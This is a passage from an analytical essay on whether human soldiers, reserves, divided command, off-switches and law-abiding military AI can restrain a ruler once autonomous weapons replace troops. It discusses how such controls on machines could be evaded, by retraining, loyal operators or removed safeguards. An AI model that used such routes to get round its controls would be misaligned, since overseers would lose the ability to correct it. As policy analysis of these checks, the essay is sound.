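The invented figures from the earlier comparison give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The machines had a 2% chance of failing each year, the brigade had a 20% chance of turning on the ruler during a failure, and his yearly risk of losing power was 0.66%. If abusing the public raised the brigade's chance of turning on him to 70%, his yearly risk would rise to 1.56%. If power is worth 100 to him, the added risk is an expected loss of 0.9 a year, and he will give up any abuse that is worth less to him than that.

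But the ruler could also dissolve the brigade and then abuse whomever he liked. His yearly risk without it is 1.0%, only 0.34 percentage points more than with a contented brigade. He will therefore give up at most 0.34 points a year to keep the soldiers happy, however angry an abuse would make them. If the machines failed ten times as often, this limit on the brigade's power to restrain him would rise to 4.3 points.

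Soldiers who have to carry out the order themselves can restrain a ruler more than the dormant brigade can. Suppose an abuse is worth 5 to him and the soldiers refuse half the time. He will not give the order if a public refusal would harm him by more than 5, as it may well do if other soldiers copy it. The dormant brigade, with its limit of 0.34, would not deter him.

Even this small effect depends on several conditions. The soldiers must hear about abuses that machines commit elsewhere, through news that the ruler doesn't control. They must care about the victims, which is unlikely if he has recruited them all from his own clan. He must believe that they would abandon him over the abuses, and that he couldn't win them back with cash when he needed them. They must also be willing to forgive some abuses, because if one massacre would turn them against him for good, he would lose no more of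 their support by committing a second.

Bribing the soldiers is easier for the ruler than giving in to them. An extra month's pay for 3,000 people costs a government almost nothing, whereas he might eventually lose office if he leaves opposition newspapers alone. Soldiers who care mainly about pay will take the money, and he can go on as before. If they do care about the public, he can let the brigade shrink without anyone having to announce it. If he stopped recruiting and a tenth of the soldiers left each year, half would be gone within seven years.

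A dormant unit could still restrain some rulers a little if failures were common and its soldiers had families in the places where the machines patrolled. But a ruler would have strong reason to reduce the failures and to recruit soldiers whose families lived elsewhere.

### Reserving uprisings for human troops

If a ruler is unlikely to keep soldiers who restrain him, somebody else would have to make him keep them. Forethought suggests a rule that would do this, and labels it speculative. Fully autonomous weapons would be allowed to fight abroad, but at home they could be used only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. If the country's own people rose up, "the human army would have sole responsibility."

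Under this rule, the ruler would need the brigade for every uprising, not only those during a machine failure, so its soldiers would again receive orders they could refuse. He would also face the guardianship dilemma in its old form, so he would want to get rid of the rule.

The ruler might not need to break the ban. He could call the protesters foreign agents, or use unarmed machines to fence in the crowd and follow its leaders home, and then need only a few dozen loyal men to make the arrests. He could also use remotely controlled weapons, which are not fully autonomous, and choose a hundred operators for their loyalty. The ban would probably have to cover every armed machine, and perhaps machines that only watch or block people. Forethought wants many independent teams to test such rules for dangerous exceptions before any army relies on them.

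In a democracy, the legislature could write the ban into law and into the army's purchase contracts for the machines, and courts could hear complaints. In a dictatorship, only a foreign supplier would have much hope of enforcing it, by building the restriction into the machines and refusing to update any that the ruler had altered. Gulf states' support for Egypt's generals suggests that many governments would rather keep a friendly ruler than make him fight fairly.

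### Dividing command of the machines

Forethought's idea of dividing command of the machines could take two forms. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so that generals had to work through their juniors. Or a panel could approve orders, with more approvals needed for bigger changes of plan and perhaps a court veto.

Junior officers who each controlled a group of machines would bring back something close to everyday refusal. If a fifth of 1,000 such officers refused to move against a crowd, 200 groups would stay where they are and the government would survive, although the other 800 might still be enough to clear the square. A panel of approvers could stop the order entirely. If five people must all agree and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, they will block the order 41% of the time. But a ruler who wants a compliant panel has only five people to replace,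 and Trump's dismissal of the top military lawyers shows how quickly an elected president can replace officials of this kind. Judges whom the ruler cannot dismiss would be a better choice for the panel.

Officers who refuse also need protection. Maurer wants Congress to pass a "safe harbor" law that would shield senior officers who defy certain orders to use force at home. He argues that the law gives them little guidance and that military criminal law may expose them to punishment. He recognises that such defiance also threatens civilian control of the military, which the officers swore to uphold. A dictator would have no reason to pass such a law or to divide command in a way that gave anyone a veto over him, though he might well divide it among officers who each had to report to him.

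The off-switches that Forethought proposes would be a cruder check. They would be remote-controlled, and hard-coded so that they did not depend on how the AI had learned to behave. In a democracy, a court or legislature could hold one. But a judge who objected to one illegal arrest would be unlikely to switch off the machines guarding the border, so each unit would need its own switch. In a dictatorship, the ruler would hold the switch himself or give it to someone he trusted.

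### Reserves that answer to regional governments

A ruler would find it harder to dissolve a reserve quietly if regional governments commanded it, because they would notice and object. The US National Guard is the closest example. State governors normally command it, but the president can call it into federal service under certain conditions, which the two sides have disputed since 2025.

When Trump took control of California's Guard in June 2025 against the governor's wishes, an appeals court let the deployment continue during the lawsuit. In October he called up Illinois troops to deploy around Chicago and brought in about 200 more from Texas, whose governor had agreed. A federal judge blocked the deployment. In December the Supreme Court refused to let it go ahead while the case continued, and Trump soon announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.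 In Washington, D.C., which has no governor, he commands the local Guard directly, and troops stayed there into 2026.

The governors of California and Illinois could object and sue, but it was the courts that stopped the Chicago deployment. A president turned down by one governor may also be able to borrow troops from another, as the Texas case showed. And governors don't always defend the public. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, until President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in federal soldiers to protect them.

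Automation would weaken this check in a simpler way, by removing the president's need to borrow a governor's troops. He borrows them because he needs people. If he had enough machines of his own, he could leave the Guard at home, and a governor's refusal would not stop him. A regional reserve would restrain him only if something like the ban on using machines against citizens were also in force. In most dictatorships the ruler chooses the governors or can dismiss them, so he would effectively control their troops too.

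### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Forethought's more confident proposal is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup. In some ways such a machine would be a better check than a soldier. The threat of prison would not deter it, it could refuse one order and carry out the next, and a ruler who had seen its test results would know in advance which orders it would refuse.

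Even where the authorities agree about the law, a machine may not know enough about a situation to judge whether an order is legal. Forethought notes that today's military AI only follows instructions, that its human operators are responsible for obeying the law, and that people may be reluctant to let machines overrule a commander. The ruler could also have the machines retrained. When Xu Qinxian objected to his orders, China's leaders had to replace him with another officer, but a single update could stop every machine in an army from refusing such orders.

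Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might strip out many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Other powerful people would lose if the leader abolished their right to see what the AI was doing, and they might resist together. And many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so a safeguard may work even if a determined leader could remove it. The last reason is the most convincing for a democracy, where a president who wanted obedient machines would have to ask engineers, officials and legislators for them, and any of those people might tell the newspapers.

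None of this helps much in a dictatorship, where the ruler can buy from a supplier with looser terms and has usually neutralized other powerful people already. He also makes the law, so if he banned gatherings of more than ten people, machines trained to obey the law would break them up, acting even against people whom some soldiers would have let go home.
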